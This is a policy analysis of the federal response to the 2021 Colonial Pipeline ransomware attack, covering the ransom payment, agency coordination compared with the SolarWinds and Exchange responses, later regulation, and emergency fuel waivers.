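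He had a better case on the technical details. CISA and the FBI published an advisory on DarkSide on the evening of May 11, with steps companies could take to protect themselves. They added the specific indicators afterward, according to Eric Goldstein, who ran CISA's cybersecurity work, in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Cyber Threats in the Pipeline* (2021). Blount remembered the indicators going out "immediately", but other pipeline companies had only general advice on the fourth day and had to wait longer for indicators they could search for.

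Colonial may not have caused all of that delay. Blount said CISA published the evidence the FBI was comfortable releasing, so the FBI may have held some back to protect its investigation. Mandiant was also still working out what had happened. Once CISA had the material, it briefed a large audience, including more than 8,000 people on one call.

Colonial never let CISA work on its systems. According to CyberScoop's *Congress pummels Colonial Pipeline CEO over government coordination after disruptive ransomware incident*, Blount told the House committee that CISA's services suited smaller companies and that Colonial already had "three sets of eyes" on its network. Besides Mandiant, it had hired Dragos, which specializes in industrial systems, and Black Hills Information Security. Representative Jim Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat, called the refusal dangerous and pointed out that some of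 the company's systems were still offline. Goldstein of CISA told the House subcommittees that turning down the agency's offer was "certainly the prerogative of a company".

### The ransom

DarkSide's ransom demand was $4.8 million, rising to $9.6 million if Colonial delayed. Blount decided on the evening of May 7 to negotiate. The company hired lawyers and outside negotiators, who dealt with the attackers and paid 75 bitcoins, worth about $4.4 million.

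At the hearing, Portman suggested that Colonial had paid on the day it discovered the attack. Blount corrected him under oath, saying the company decided to negotiate that evening and paid the next day, which was May 8. Press accounts of the House hearing also give that date.

Blount said he understood that the decision was "solely ours as a private company". In written answers published with the hearing record, Colonial said it had not told the FBI or CISA on May 7 that it intended to pay, because it had not yet decided. It knew that the government discouraged payment. Goldstein explained the policy at the House hearing, saying that victims who pay may not get their data back and that each payment encourages further attacks.

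Colonial did check whether DarkSide was under US sanctions, because paying a sanctioned person or group can be a federal offense. Its outside experts searched the Treasury's sanctions list and found no entry for DarkSide, and the FBI also indicated on the May 7 call that the attackers were not under sanctions. Blount, who was not on the call, believed that nobody had discussed the ransom that day. But victims care whether their attackers are under sanctions mainly because they may pay them, so the FBI could well have guessed that Colonial might pay.

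The accounts also differ on when the FBI received the address of the attackers' bitcoin wallet. Colonial's written answer gives Saturday afternoon, May 8, while CyberScoop's account of Blount's House testimony gives May 9. CyberScoop also reports that Colonial did not discuss the payment itself with the FBI until May 12, the day the pipeline restarted. In either case, investigators could start tracing the money early, and Colonial said it understood that its cooperation had helped them.

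On June 7 the Justice Department announced that it had seized 63.7 of the 75 bitcoins. The seized coins were worth only about half of the ransom's original dollar value, because the price of bitcoin had fallen sharply since Colonial paid. Portman warned that the department would not be able to do the same in other cases. Colonial also had cyber insurance, and Blount expected the insurers to cover its claim for the ransom.

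The payment may not have helped much. Blount said that the attackers' decryption tool worked "to some degree" but was not perfect. Colonial said in written answers that its backups were critical to a quick recovery and let it start bringing important systems back within hours of containing the attack. But on the evening of May 7 Blount did not know how much of the network the attackers had damaged, and Mandiant took days to go through the backups. He was paying for a second way to recover in case the backups failed, which is easier to defend than paying when he already knew they would work. Colonial's emergency plans had not mentioned ransom, so he had to decide whether to pay in a single day.

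### Who could have kept the fuel moving

Nobody outside the company could have stopped or delayed the shutdown. By the time federal officials joined the call just after noon, the pipeline had been shut down for about six hours, so the government could have influenced only the restart.

Few of the federal government's legal powers were suited to making Colonial run its pipeline. The TSA could issue pipeline security directives with the force of regulation, but ordering a company to run a pipeline that it feared an intruder might control would have been a strange use of that power. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), which regulates pipeline safety, can make an operator shut or restrict a dangerous line, which is the opposite of ordering it to run. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, another of the agencies Colonial notified, mainly regulates oil pipelines'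 rates and terms of service. The energy secretary can order power plants to run in an emergency, but that authority does not cover fuel pipelines.

The president had broader emergency powers. Under the Defense Production Act, for example, the president can require companies to give certain orders priority. The White House might have used the act to decide whose fuel moved first, but the act was poorly suited to overruling an operator who said the line was unsafe. No senator at the June 8 hearing suggested that the government should have forced a restart.

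An order would also have required technical knowledge that the government did not have. On May 11, CISA still did not know exactly what had happened inside the company. Had officials ordered a restart that day, they would have had to rely on Colonial's own account of the danger or guess that it was wrong.

Before the full restart, Colonial moved some fuel by running small portions of the system by hand, and on the night of May 10 it temporarily restored service between North Carolina and Maryland. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, asked whether it could have run the whole pipeline by hand. Blount said the operations team had considered this and judged that repairing the computers would be quicker. He added that many of the people who had once run pipelines by hand had retired or were about to.

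In May 2022 PHMSA sent Colonial a notice of probable violation and proposed a penalty of $986,400. Its inspectors had examined Colonial's control rooms in 2020, before the attack. They alleged, among other things, that the company had not planned adequately for shutting down and restarting the pipeline by hand, and PHMSA said this had contributed to the national effects of the outage. A company can contest such allegations before PHMSA issues a final order.

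The notice did not fault the decision to shut down. The government could not make Colonial run its pipeline on May 8, but its safety rules let it require the company to prepare, years in advance, to run the pipeline without computers.

### The reviews Colonial postponed

Pipeline cybersecurity was voluntary in 2021. The TSA published guidelines, offered reviews and relied on companies to accept them. Representative Bonnie Watson Coleman, a New Jersey Democrat who chaired a House subcommittee, said the TSA had asked Colonial at least 13 times to take part in physical and cyber reviews. Colonial cited the pandemic and sometimes did not answer the agency's emails. Three weeks after the attack, it agreed to have the cyber review in late July.

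Blount said he was shocked to hear that Colonial had "refused" a new TSA review, and blamed the delay on the pandemic and a move to new offices. Sonya Proctor, who ran the TSA's work on surface transportation, was gentler than the members of Congress. She described a long relationship with Colonial that included earlier reviews of its security plans, and said they had been discussing the new review for some time. The company faced no legal consequences for the delay.

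Blount doubted that the review would have found the old remote-access profile, because he thought the review was a questionnaire. According to Proctor's written testimony, however, the TSA and CISA also examined the design of a company's network and analyzed traffic from selected critical parts of it. Even so, they could easily have missed one forgotten profile on the business network.

The review might have done more to shorten the outage than to prevent the break-in. It examined the IT and OT networks and tested whether a company had designed its control systems to be reliable. If Colonial had known in May that its two networks were properly separated, its managers would have had better grounds to restart sooner. After the attack, the company hired Dragos partly to improve that separation.

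The TSA could not have reviewed every pipeline company quickly. Its pipeline security staff had grown from six positions to 34 since 2019, but only eight people had completed the full cybersecurity training. The TSA and CISA expected to finish 52 reviews in the 2021 fiscal year. At that pace, they would have needed about two years to cover the 100 most critical operators, and the country had more than 3,000 pipeline companies.

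### What the law has required since 2021

The TSA's first directive, which took effect on May 28, 2021, required operators of critical pipelines to report incidents, name a cybersecurity coordinator who could be reached at any hour, compare their defenses with the TSA's guidelines, and send the agency a plan for fixing any gaps. Blount said that Colonial's actions from May 7 had matched the new standards almost exactly. They did match on reporting, but the requirement to look for gaps would have been most useful before the attack.

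A second directive, in July 2021, required specific protections, including the patching rule that industry complained about, as described earlier. The 2022 version gave companies more choice of method but set the results they had to achieve, such as keeping the OT network running if the IT network fails, which directly addresses Colonial's problem. The TSA also extended the time for reporting incidents from 12 hours to 24.

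Because these were emergency orders, the TSA could issue them without the usual public consultation, but it had to keep renewing them. It regulated the pipeline industry this way for more than three years before proposing a permanent rule for pipelines and railroads in November 2024. It took comments on the proposal until February 2025.

The 2022 reporting law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, covers far more industries. It also lets CISA subpoena a company that it believes has failed to report. But companies have no duty to report under the law until CISA's implementing rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, missed its October 2025 deadline to finish it, and set a new target of May 2026.

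Under the law's deadlines, Colonial would have had to make some of its disclosures earlier. It would have had until the early morning of May 10 to give CISA whatever technical details it had, a day before Wales told the Senate that his agency was still waiting for them. The ransom report would have been due on May 9, three days before the company discussed the payment with the FBI. That report would still have come after the payment, because the law requires companies to report ransom payments but not to get approval for them.

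The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that voluntarily give the government information about cyber threats, including from some lawsuits and from public-records requests. Goldstein told the House subcommittees that one of CISA's goals was to make sure companies understood and used these protections. Representative Diana Harshbarger, a Tennessee Republican, said that companies in her district kept quiet about attacks for fear of losing customers or being called before Congress. The 2015 law does not protect companies against either.

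Congress set that law to expire on September 30, 2025, and let it lapse. A funding bill revived it in November 2025 until January 30, 2026, and a later one extended it to September 30, 2026. Companies may still share information during a lapse, but their lawyers have more reason to hesitate. The law protected Colonial and Mandiant when they gave the FBI and CISA their technical data in May 2021. Short extensions make it hard for a company to promise that it will share such data in the next attack.

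### How far to leave it to the operator

Colonial had a very strong case for shutting down on its own in the first hour. Waiting for the noon call would have meant running the pipeline for six more hours without knowing who might be able to control it. Colonial earns its money by moving fuel, so it had no obvious incentive to shut down unnecessarily.

Colonial's interests matched the public's less closely in the years before the attack. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, asked Blount whether the company's cost-benefit analyses had counted the effects of a cyberattack on consumers or the wider economy. "I would not say that we approached it that way," he replied. He said the board had never refused money for safety or security. But if Colonial counted only its own losses, it would still have spent too little from the public's point of view, because much of the harm from an outage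 fell on drivers, airports and ambulance services.

Hawley cited a report that Colonial had paid its owners $670 million in 2018, more than its net income that year. Blount answered that the company had spent over $200 million on IT in five years and $1.5 billion on the integrity of the system. Colonial would not say, even in writing, how much of the IT money went to cybersecurity. The comparison proves less than Hawley wanted, since a second login check on one old account would have cost very little. It does support requiring minimum protections instead of relying on a company's budget.

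The ransom is a harder case. Blount had a serious public reason to pay, because he feared a longer outage would harm emergency services. But paying mostly harms the criminals' next victims, and Colonial expected its insurers to bear the cost. A ban on payments might have reduced that harm over time, but it would have left the East Coast dependent on backups that nobody had finished checking. Requiring Colonial to tell the FBI before paying would have been a smaller step. It would have given agents a chance to prepare to trace the payment and left the decision to the company.

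The government could also have asked for more during the restart. By May 8 Colonial had time to explain its decisions, and officials had good reason to ask which systems were delaying the restart and what evidence there was of danger to the OT network. Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, recalled Blount telling him that Colonial had refused no federal request for information. But four days into the outage, CISA was still waiting for technical details and could not have judged the danger for itself. An agency with a right to that evidence could have challenged a slow restart or supported a cautious one, while leaving Colonial's operators in control of the pipeline.

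## Whether a formal coordination group made a difference

Federal agencies formed a UCG for SolarWinds but not for Colonial Pipeline. The incidents came five months apart and mostly the same agencies handled both, so comparing them gives a rough test of what a formal group adds. The UCG for the Microsoft Exchange break-ins, formed two months before the Colonial attack, is a third case.

### The SolarWinds group

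CISA, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) announced the group on December 16, 2020. The NSA supported them, although PPD-41 does not make it a lead agency.

GAO's account suggests that each agency mostly did the work the directive would have given it even without the group. The FBI identified victims, gathered evidence about the attackers and sent its Cyber Action Team, whose members are trained in digital forensics. CISA gave technical help to those who asked and passed warnings to industry. ODNI sent the National Security Council a daily report and held a weekly call with the intelligence agencies. The NSA supplied intelligence to the others and advised the military and its contractors. The group met every day at first, and the National Security Council hosted a separate weekly meeting.

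GAO's timeline lists 20 public steps between the group's announcement and its end in April 2021. CISA took 14 alone. They included Sparrow, a tool released on December 24 that looks for suspicious activity in Microsoft's cloud, two reports analyzing the attackers' malware, and a second tool that searches an organization's own servers. The NSA took one step alone, and four were joint, counting the announcement. The other was an FBI notice of December 21, written in coordination with the group, that helped companies check whether the attackers had exploited their copies of Orion.

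This count understates the cooperation, because a document in one agency's name may depend on another's work. CISA's guidance of December 30, for example, relied on the NSA's inspection of a new Orion release. But the agencies published and gave orders under their own names and legal powers, as PPD-41 intends. The group could not reassign an agency's investigators, release a classified report against its owner's wishes or make a department finish CISA's required steps.

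### A new president and a named lead

The group was five weeks old when Joe Biden succeeded Donald Trump on January 20, 2021. Ihme and colleagues argue that the response lacked a lead in December partly because the White House had no cybersecurity adviser. The Trump administration had abolished the post of cybersecurity coordinator in 2018. Under the White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), that coordinator or an equivalent successor chairs the Cyber Response Group, which settles disputes that a UCG cannot resolve.

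On February 10, the day after Warner and Rubio asked the agencies for a clear leader, the administration confirmed that Anne Neuberger was in charge of the response. By then the group had existed for 56 days, and it would continue for another 68. As a National Security Council official, Neuberger could call the agencies together and take their disagreements to more senior officials, but she could not command their staff because her appointment did not change PPD-41.

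It is hard to tell what Neuberger's appointment achieved. Thirteen of the 20 steps in GAO's timeline came before it, but agencies naturally issue most of their warnings in the first weeks. The appointment gave outsiders one official who could speak for the whole response, and a week later she announced the first firm count of breached agencies. GAO does not describe any dispute she settled or any task she moved from one agency to another.

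When the White House ended the group in April, it wrongly claimed that the Biden administration had convened it. The error obscured a strength of the system. The group, formed under the previous administration, kept the same members and division of work through a change of president, when many senior officials leave at once. The agencies might have managed this without a UCG, since PPD-41 assigns their roles in advance, but an existing group with regular meetings probably made it easier for new officials to join the response.

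### The Exchange group and its company members

Microsoft disclosed in early March 2021 that attackers were exploiting previously unknown flaws in Exchange, and estimated that about 400,000 customers worldwide were at risk. Installing Microsoft's patch did not shut out attackers who had already got in, because they could leave behind a web shell, a script that let them keep controlling the server remotely.

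CISA issued an emergency directive to civilian agencies on March 3 and published a joint advisory with the FBI on March 10, before the UCG first met on March 16. A CISA official told GAO that about ten companies took part in the response. They were formal partners, whereas companies had helped the SolarWinds group only informally. An ODNI official said the companies pointed out obstacles and provided information on the full extent of the attack. CISA also developed a way to track how many servers remained exposed, so the group could see whether its warnings were working.

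Formal membership suited the Exchange problem because server owners needed to learn about a patch and install it, and Microsoft had the patch and could contact its customers directly. The same arrangement might have worked less well in December, when the SolarWinds investigators were looking for Russian spies and using intelligence that few company employees could see. Membership also carries a risk, because a vendor in the group has an interest in how the government describes its product's flaws.

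One of the most forceful measures, removing web shells from victims' servers in the United States, required a warrant, which the Justice Department obtained on April 9. Members of a UCG can agree that such a step is useful, but the group has no authority to enter a private company's computers.

All 23 civilian agencies that GAO examined patched or disconnected their Exchange servers, and none of the 24 major agencies declared a major incident. The White House ended the Exchange group about five weeks after its first meeting, at the same time as the SolarWinds group.

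### Why Colonial had no group

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Colonial Pipeline* (2021), published on May 11 while the pipeline was still shut, the attack did not lead to a Unified Coordination Group (UCG) because, unlike SolarWinds, it had affected only one company.

PPD-41 contains no such rule. The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) defines a significant cyber incident by the harm it is likely to cause, and lets officials count related incidents together without requiring more than one. The 2016 response plan's severity scale also rates expected harm and does not count victims. The closest support for the research service's reason is the plural "owners and operators" of infrastructure in the provision for compulsory UCGs. But the same sentence concerns operators for whom a single incident could be catastrophic,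 so waiting for a second victim would make little sense.

The research service's explanation fits what officials did that spring. They formed groups for two incidents with thousands of potential victims but not for Colonial, which had one. They formed the Exchange group even though no major federal agency reported a major incident. This makes some practical sense, because a group that must warn thousands of organizations has more to coordinate than one whose only victim has already hired Mandiant. But under PPD-41, responders are also expected to find other companies with the same weakness and assess the effects on a whole region, and Colonial's shutdown made both tasks urgent.

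Ihme and colleagues instead say that no UCG was formed because the attack never received the "significant" label that one requires. Bennie Thompson, the Mississippi Democrat who chaired the House Committee on Homeland Security, said the same at the June 2021 hearing. He thought the judgment was plainly wrong and suggested asking the people who had been trying to find gasoline whether the attack was significant.

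The War College account follows PPD-41 more closely, but it doesn't explain why officials withheld the label. They could have argued on May 10 that serious harm was not yet likely. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, a deputy national security adviser, said that day that there was no supply shortage, although officials were preparing for one. But that argument was weak even then, because the test is whether harm to the economy or public confidence is likely, and the pipeline supplied nearly half of the East Coast's fuel. The argument became weaker each day the pipeline stayed shut.

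Missing information may have played a part. Ihme and colleagues report that, after the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, congressional researchers concluded that CISA probably lacked the information it needed to declare a significant incident. CISA was also short of technical details from Colonial, but those would mainly have shown how the attackers got in. Officials already knew that the pipeline had stopped, which was enough to judge the likely harm.

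Even with the label, a UCG would have been required only if Colonial was on the Homeland Security list of the most critical operators. CISA's *Support to Critical Infrastructure at Greatest Risk (“Section 9 Report”) Summary* describes a list the department updates each year under Executive Order 13636, issued in 2013. The order's criteria closely match PPD-41's wording, so this is almost certainly the list the directive means.

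Colonial's presence on the list does not appear to be public, because the order requires the department to notify companies confidentially. Colonial looks like a strong candidate because its pipeline supplies so much of the East Coast's fuel. If it was listed, officials who called the attack significant would have had to form a UCG, which may have given them a reason to avoid the word. There is no evidence that this influenced them.

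If Colonial was not listed, the White House could still have chosen to form a group, and any two of the FBI, Homeland Security and the Energy Department could have requested one. It is unclear whether any agency considered asking.

### The group the Energy Department led

The White House instead assembled an interagency team led by the Energy Department. Sherwood-Randall described the team at a May 10 briefing, which Neuberger also attended. Nextgov's *Energy Department Leading White House Interagency Response to Pipeline Attack* reports that she named CISA, the FBI, the pipeline safety regulator, the Treasury and the Defense Department as members, along with unspecified others.

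This team had much in common with a UCG. It included the lead agencies for threat response and asset response, as well as the Energy Department, which would have had to join a real UCG as the energy sector's agency. Sherwood-Randall did not name ODNI, the third lead agency, although Neuberger said the intelligence community was checking whether a foreign government had ties to the attackers. She also did not name the TSA, which oversaw pipeline security. CISA represented the TSA's parent department but had less direct experience of regulating pipelines.

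Under the annex's provision for incidents with both cyber and physical effects, a UCG could have left the fuel shortage to the Energy Department while the FBI and CISA kept their usual roles, which is close to what happened. Designating the team a UCG would have required the agencies to assign senior executives, staff and resources to it. Because officials called it an interagency team instead, the White House and the agencies could decide how much each agency took part.

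At the June hearing, Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, said the administration appeared to have departed from the national response plan "in a number of ways". Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican, said members of both parties had been concerned that the Energy Department was chosen over CISA and the TSA. He acknowledged that the witnesses from those agencies had not made the decision, and urged the White House to give CISA more standing.

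The committee had a stake in the question because it oversees Homeland Security and not the Energy Department. Its members were also arguing about which agency should regulate pipeline cybersecurity. Officials at the energy regulator and some members of Congress had long wanted to move that responsibility to the Energy Department, and one commissioner repeated the call the day after the attack. Bonnie Watson Coleman and Carlos Gimenez, who led one of the two subcommittees for their parties, both opposed the idea. Choosing the Energy Department to manage one fuel shortage did not settle the issue, but the objectors had reason to fear that it would help the case for a transfer.

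Blount, by contrast, praised the single point of contact that the arrangement gave Colonial. SolarWinds' chief executive had complained of dealing with several agencies, even though that response had a UCG. A company that wants one contact in Washington may therefore benefit more from a designated lead agency than from a UCG. However, Blount was speaking to senators when Colonial needed goodwill, and the company still dealt separately with the FBI and CISA about the investigation.

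A formal group would not have solved the problem that most troubled Clarke. She asked what CISA could do if a victim declined its help, hired FireEye instead, shared no information or never reported the attack. PPD-41 gives a UCG no power over a private company, so Colonial could have declined a UCG's help just as it declined CISA's.

### How long agencies took to act together

The table compares the coordination lags in the three cases, using the earliest dates that public documents support. For SolarWinds, the count begins on December 8, when FireEye announced that it was working with the FBI on its own breach.

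| Step | SolarWinds | Microsoft Exchange | Colonial Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government known to be aware | December 8, 2020 | March 3, 2021 | Morning of May 7, 2021 |
| First documented joint step | UCG announcement, 8 days later | CISA and FBI advisory, 7 days later | FBI and CISA call with Colonial, about 7 hours later at most |
| First coordinated technical warning to industry | 13 days | 7 days | 4 days |
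| Interagency group in place | 8 days (UCG) | 13 days (UCG) | 3 days at most (Energy-led team) |

Colonial had the shortest lag on every measure, even though it had no UCG. The SolarWinds figures depend on the starting date. On December 8, nobody had publicly linked Orion to the attack. If the count begins with CISA's emergency directive on December 13, the UCG took three days and the FBI notice eight. If it begins with the attack that the Justice Department reportedly found in May 2020, the lag was about seven months.

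The Exchange figures are also uncertain because the government may have heard from Microsoft before March 3. GAO gives the date of the Exchange group's first meeting, but only the announcement date for the SolarWinds group, whose members may have met earlier. The table therefore doesn't establish that the second UCG took five days longer to form than the first.

CISA and the FBI published their joint advisory in the Exchange case six days before the UCG met, and they published one in the Colonial case without a UCG. Evidently, two agencies that know each other well don't need a formal group to write a warning together.

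Colonial was also an easier case to coordinate. The company called the FBI on the first morning, and the FBI told CISA within hours, though E&E News' *Pipeline hack exposes federal holes in U.S. cyber oversight* treated that indirect route as a weakness. Neuberger said the ransomware was a known type that the FBI had investigated many times. The SolarWinds attackers used a new method and hid their work for months, and the agencies investigating them were also victims.

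Experience may also explain some of the difference. By May 2021 CISA and the FBI had spent several months in two UCGs, and Neuberger had overseen both. If those groups built habits and personal contacts that sped up the Colonial response, they deserve some of the credit for it, even though no UCG was formed for Colonial. The dates cannot show whether this happened.

Officials are also more likely to form a UCG when many organizations are at risk, and those incidents take longer to resolve with or without one. A slower response with a UCG is therefore weak evidence that UCGs slow things down. The faster Colonial response shows that agencies can start working together within hours without a UCG, at least when the victim contacts them and the attackers are already familiar.

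### What the members gained

Most of the evidence that the group helped comes from its members. They praised the central forum and told GAO that working with companies had helped them learn the scale of the SolarWinds breach, see how many Exchange servers still needed patches, and build trust for later incidents.

Jennifer Franks, who directs GAO's work on information technology and cybersecurity, told Federal News Network that agencies had benefited from hearing "one sound, one voice" and knowing whom to follow. She also said her team had not followed the breaches in depth from detection to recovery and had made no new recommendations, because the report was mainly meant to describe what had happened. The report cannot show how the response would have gone without a UCG.

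The benefits may have been smaller for state and local agencies. Ihme and colleagues write that those affected by SolarWinds reportedly had little or no access to federal response teams. PPD-41 allows states to join a UCG, but all four agencies in the SolarWinds UCG were federal.

The officials' complaints are more specific than their praise. A CISA official said it was hard to pass data from law enforcement to other agencies and companies, and an ODNI official blamed differing classification levels for delays. Both wanted a shared channel other than email, and the ODNI official thought staff should not have had to distribute information by hand.

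Some of these problems were practical. A secure shared system would have helped, and the agencies could have built one before the crisis. Other problems came from the group's own instructions. The annex requires a UCG to share information quickly, but also to protect intelligence sources, criminal investigations and companies' private data. When an FBI agent believes that publishing an attacker's internet address will ruin an investigation, the group can arrange a discussion, but the bureau still decides.

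The same difficulty arose in the Colonial case, where CISA published only what the FBI was comfortable releasing. A formal group might have brought the disagreement to senior officials sooner. But the SolarWinds group met daily at first and still found law enforcement data hard to share, so a UCG probably would not have got the DarkSide indicators to other pipeline companies much faster. Congress or the president could do more by setting deadlines for releasing technical data about an attack than by requiring more meetings.

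### The reviews that followed

After the SolarWinds group dissolved, the National Security Council conducted the review that PPD-41 requires, a 60-day study of the response. Officials told GAO there would be no formal review of the Exchange response, although that incident also had a UCG and the annex makes no exception. The requirement did not apply to Colonial, which had no UCG.

The SolarWinds review remains restricted to official use, so GAO could not publish its contents in detail and relied on interviews with people who had contributed. They described broad aims, such as investing more in detecting and responding to attacks, working better with companies, and improving how agencies obtain and share threat intelligence. The public summary does not address whether the group sped up any decision or whether a lead official in December would have improved the response.

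Biden's executive order of May 12, 2021, covered many of the same subjects. If the review ran its full 60 days after the group dissolved in April, it ended about a month after he signed the order. The National Security Council official described the review as a companion to the order, so the White House had apparently chosen many of its remedies before it finished studying the response.

The same order called for a more public inquiry. It required the Secretary of Homeland Security to set up a Cyber Safety Review Board of government and private experts, and to convene it after any incident that led to a UCG. The board's first task was to study SolarWinds. The order set no deadline for creating the board, which still did not exist in December 2021, a year after the breach became public.

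The department established the board in February 2022 and had it start with a serious flaw in Log4j, free software that many programs use to keep logs, instead of SolarWinds. Officials said this was because others had already studied SolarWinds closely. That was true of the malware, which security companies had examined in detail, but much less true of the government's own response, because the fullest official study of it was the restricted review.

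The board later published reports on the extortion group Lapsus$ and on a 2023 Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's cloud email. In the second, it blamed Microsoft for a series of avoidable errors, so it was evidently willing to criticize a powerful company that worked closely with the government. The board could not subpoena witnesses or documents, but a similarly frank report on SolarWinds could have compared what the Justice Department and CISA knew in 2020 and tested whether the UCG helped.

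In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including the board, and invited them to reapply. The board was then investigating Chinese break-ins at American telecommunications companies and had not produced a report on SolarWinds.

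## Federal fuel waivers during the Colonial outage

Federal officials could not make Colonial run its pipeline, but they could relax rules that limited other ways of moving or selling fuel. Three departments and agencies did so under four legal powers between May 9 and May 13, 2021. Colonial began restarting the pipeline on the evening of May 12.

| Date | Agency | Rule it relaxed | Legal basis | Scope |
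|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 9, 2:45 p.m. | Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) | Limits on truck drivers' hours | Emergency exemption in federal trucking rules, 49 CFR 390.23 | 17 states and Washington, D.C., until June 8 |
| May 11, 7:50 a.m. | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Summer rules for cleaner-burning gasoline | Clean Air Act, section 211(c)(4)(C) | D.C. and parts of Maryland, Pennsylvania and Virginia, until May 18 |
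| May 11, later | EPA | Summer rules for all gasoline | Same | 12 states (only part of Florida) and D.C., until May 31 |
| May 11, evening | Department of Transportation | Truck weight limits on Interstate highways | 23 U.S.C. 127(i) and earlier disaster declarations | Ten states, with end dates from June 4 to September 7 |
| May 12 | Department of Homeland Security | Ban on foreign ships between US ports (Jones Act) | "National defense" waiver | One cargo |
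| May 13 | Department of Homeland Security | Same | Same | One cargo |

### Drivers' hours and truck weights

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) regulates truck safety within the Department of Transportation. Its regional officials issued the *Regional Emergency Declaration Under 49 CFR § 390.23* (2021) on a Sunday afternoon, about 56 hours after the pipeline stopped. The declaration was a regional transport measure, not a presidential emergency. FMCSA's *Clarification to the Applicability of Emergency Exemptions* (2023) explains that the president, a governor or the agency itself can trigger the emergency exemption from truck safety rules, so Biden did not have to act.

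Truck drivers normally have to rest for 10 hours after driving for 11. The declaration lifted those limits for anyone hauling gasoline, diesel or jet fuel into the affected states. It took effect immediately, and drivers did not have to apply. But it left in place the rules on commercial licenses, drug testing and hazardous cargo, so it could lengthen the shifts of drivers already qualified to haul fuel but could not add new ones.

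Longer shifts help when a terminal that depends on Colonial runs dry and drivers must travel farther to load at one on another pipeline or at a port. A driver who spends 14 hours at the wheel instead of 11 covers about a quarter more miles. The risk is a tired driver hauling gasoline. The May 9 declaration suspended even the general ban on driving while too tired to be safe. The ban was back in force by June 4, when FMCSA's *Extension and Modification of the Amended Regional Emergency Declaration* (2021) continued the relief in ten states.

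Raising weight limits was harder, because federal law caps truck weights on Interstate highways. States may issue special permits for overweight trucks carrying relief supplies only after the president declares a major disaster under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law. FMCSA and FHWA's *Questions and Answers on Colonial Pipeline Emergency* (2021) sets out this condition, which still applied when the National Academies published their permit guidance for states in *Transporting Freight in Emergencies* (2024).

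Federal officials relied on disasters unrelated to the pipeline to let states issue permits for overweight fuel trucks. USDOT (2021) announced that the department and the White House had decided to accept any major disaster declared in the previous 120 days. Ten states qualified. South Carolina did not, although about half its gas stations had no gasoline in mid-May, according to GasBuddy figures in Transport Topics. The ten states still had to issue the permits themselves, and it is unclear how many they issued. North Carolina and Georgia had already raised their own weight limits for tank trucks.

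### Gasoline blends

Summer gasoline must evaporate less readily than winter gasoline because its vapors help form ozone. Regulators measure this tendency to evaporate as vapor pressure, in pounds per square inch (psi). The summer limits for terminals took effect on May 1, six days before the shutdown. Some areas, including Washington, must also sell a cleaner "reformulated" gasoline.

Under EPA's *May 2021 Fuel Waiver Concerning the Colonial Pipeline Shutdown* (2021), suppliers in those areas could use ordinary summer gasoline instead. A much broader second waiver, which EPA (2021) announced later the same day, let suppliers sell winter gasoline of up to 13.5 psi and mix grades that they normally had to keep apart, according to S&P Global's *US 'stands ready' for shippers' Jones Act waiver requests* (2021).

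These waivers made more of the fuel already on the East Coast legal to sell where it was needed, though they did not move any fuel. They could work within a day, and S&P Global reported muted trading in reformulated grades on the Gulf Coast on May 11, probably because of the first waiver. Their effect depended on how much fuel in nearby tanks could not have been sold locally without them, and the EPA's letters give no figure for that.

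To waive fuel requirements under the Clean Air Act, EPA Administrator Michael Regan had to find that the shortage was extreme and unusual, that nobody could reasonably have foreseen its cause, and that poor planning by fuel suppliers was not to blame. He also had to limit the waiver to the smallest area that would address the problem. His finding about planning covered only fuel suppliers, so it doesn't clear Colonial, which transports the fuel, of poor planning.

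### Foreign ships

The Jones Act of 1920 requires goods moving between two US ports to travel on ships built and registered in the United States, with mostly American owners and crews. Waiving it would let foreign tankers carry gasoline from Gulf refineries to ports such as Savannah and Charleston. The law allows a waiver only when it is "necessary in the interest of national defense". According to Winston & Strawn's *Coastal Pipeline Jones Act Waiver Post-Mortem* (2021), Homeland Security claimed to meet that test without explaining how.

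On May 11 the Maritime Administration asked shipowners to report the same day which American tankers were free (USDOT 2021). The American Waterways Operators, a trade group that defends the Jones Act, said there was plenty of spare capacity. A shipbroker told the energy news service Argus that every suitable American vessel near the Gulf Coast was already booked. Both the trade group and the broker had a commercial interest in the answer. The White House did not publish the survey's findings.

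Homeland Security mostly sided with the American shipowners. Argus' *US denied some Jones Act waivers in May* (2021) draws on letters that the news service obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. One company, which shipping sources identified as the refiner Valero, had asked for waivers to move eight cargoes. Alejandro Mayorkas, the Homeland Security secretary, approved one on May 12 and refused the other seven. He said American ships could carry six of those, and the seventh would not arrive until June 1.

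The second waiver went to another refiner, Citgo, after the pipeline had restarted. Argus' *US issues second Jones Act shipping waiver* reported that Citgo's Malta-registered tanker, the *Forres Park*, was still loading in Louisiana at that point. The ship delivered diesel to New Jersey in late May, but the worst shortages were of gasoline in the Southeast, so even a quicker voyage would have done little to relieve them.

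The Maritime Executive's *Biden Approves Second Jones Act Waiver to Address Fuel Shortage* put Citgo's cargo at 200,000 barrels and called Valero's comparable. Together they would total about 400,000 barrels, which Colonial moves in about four hours at full capacity.

### Replacing the pipeline with trucks

A large gasoline tanker truck holds roughly 8,500 to 9,000 gallons, so replacing Colonial's full flow of about 100 million gallons a day would take:

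- 100,000,000 ÷ 9,000 = about 11,100 truckloads, with the larger load
- 100,000,000 ÷ 8,500 = about 11,800 truckloads, with the smaller one

A full truck would have to leave the Gulf Coast every seven or eight seconds, day and night. The actual number of trucks would be higher because diesel weighs more than gasoline, so trucks carrying it reach the weight limit with fewer gallons. Even if every truck were allowed to carry a tenth more, more than 10,000 would still be needed each day.

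Each truck also has to drive back, which raises the number needed. Atlanta is about 800 miles from Houston by road, so a round trip at 50 miles an hour takes 32 hours of driving, or about two and a half days with loading and normal rest. A fleet making only that trip would need at least 28,000 trucks and as many drivers. Existing tankers were already in use, because they carry fuel from terminals to gas stations even when the pipeline is running.

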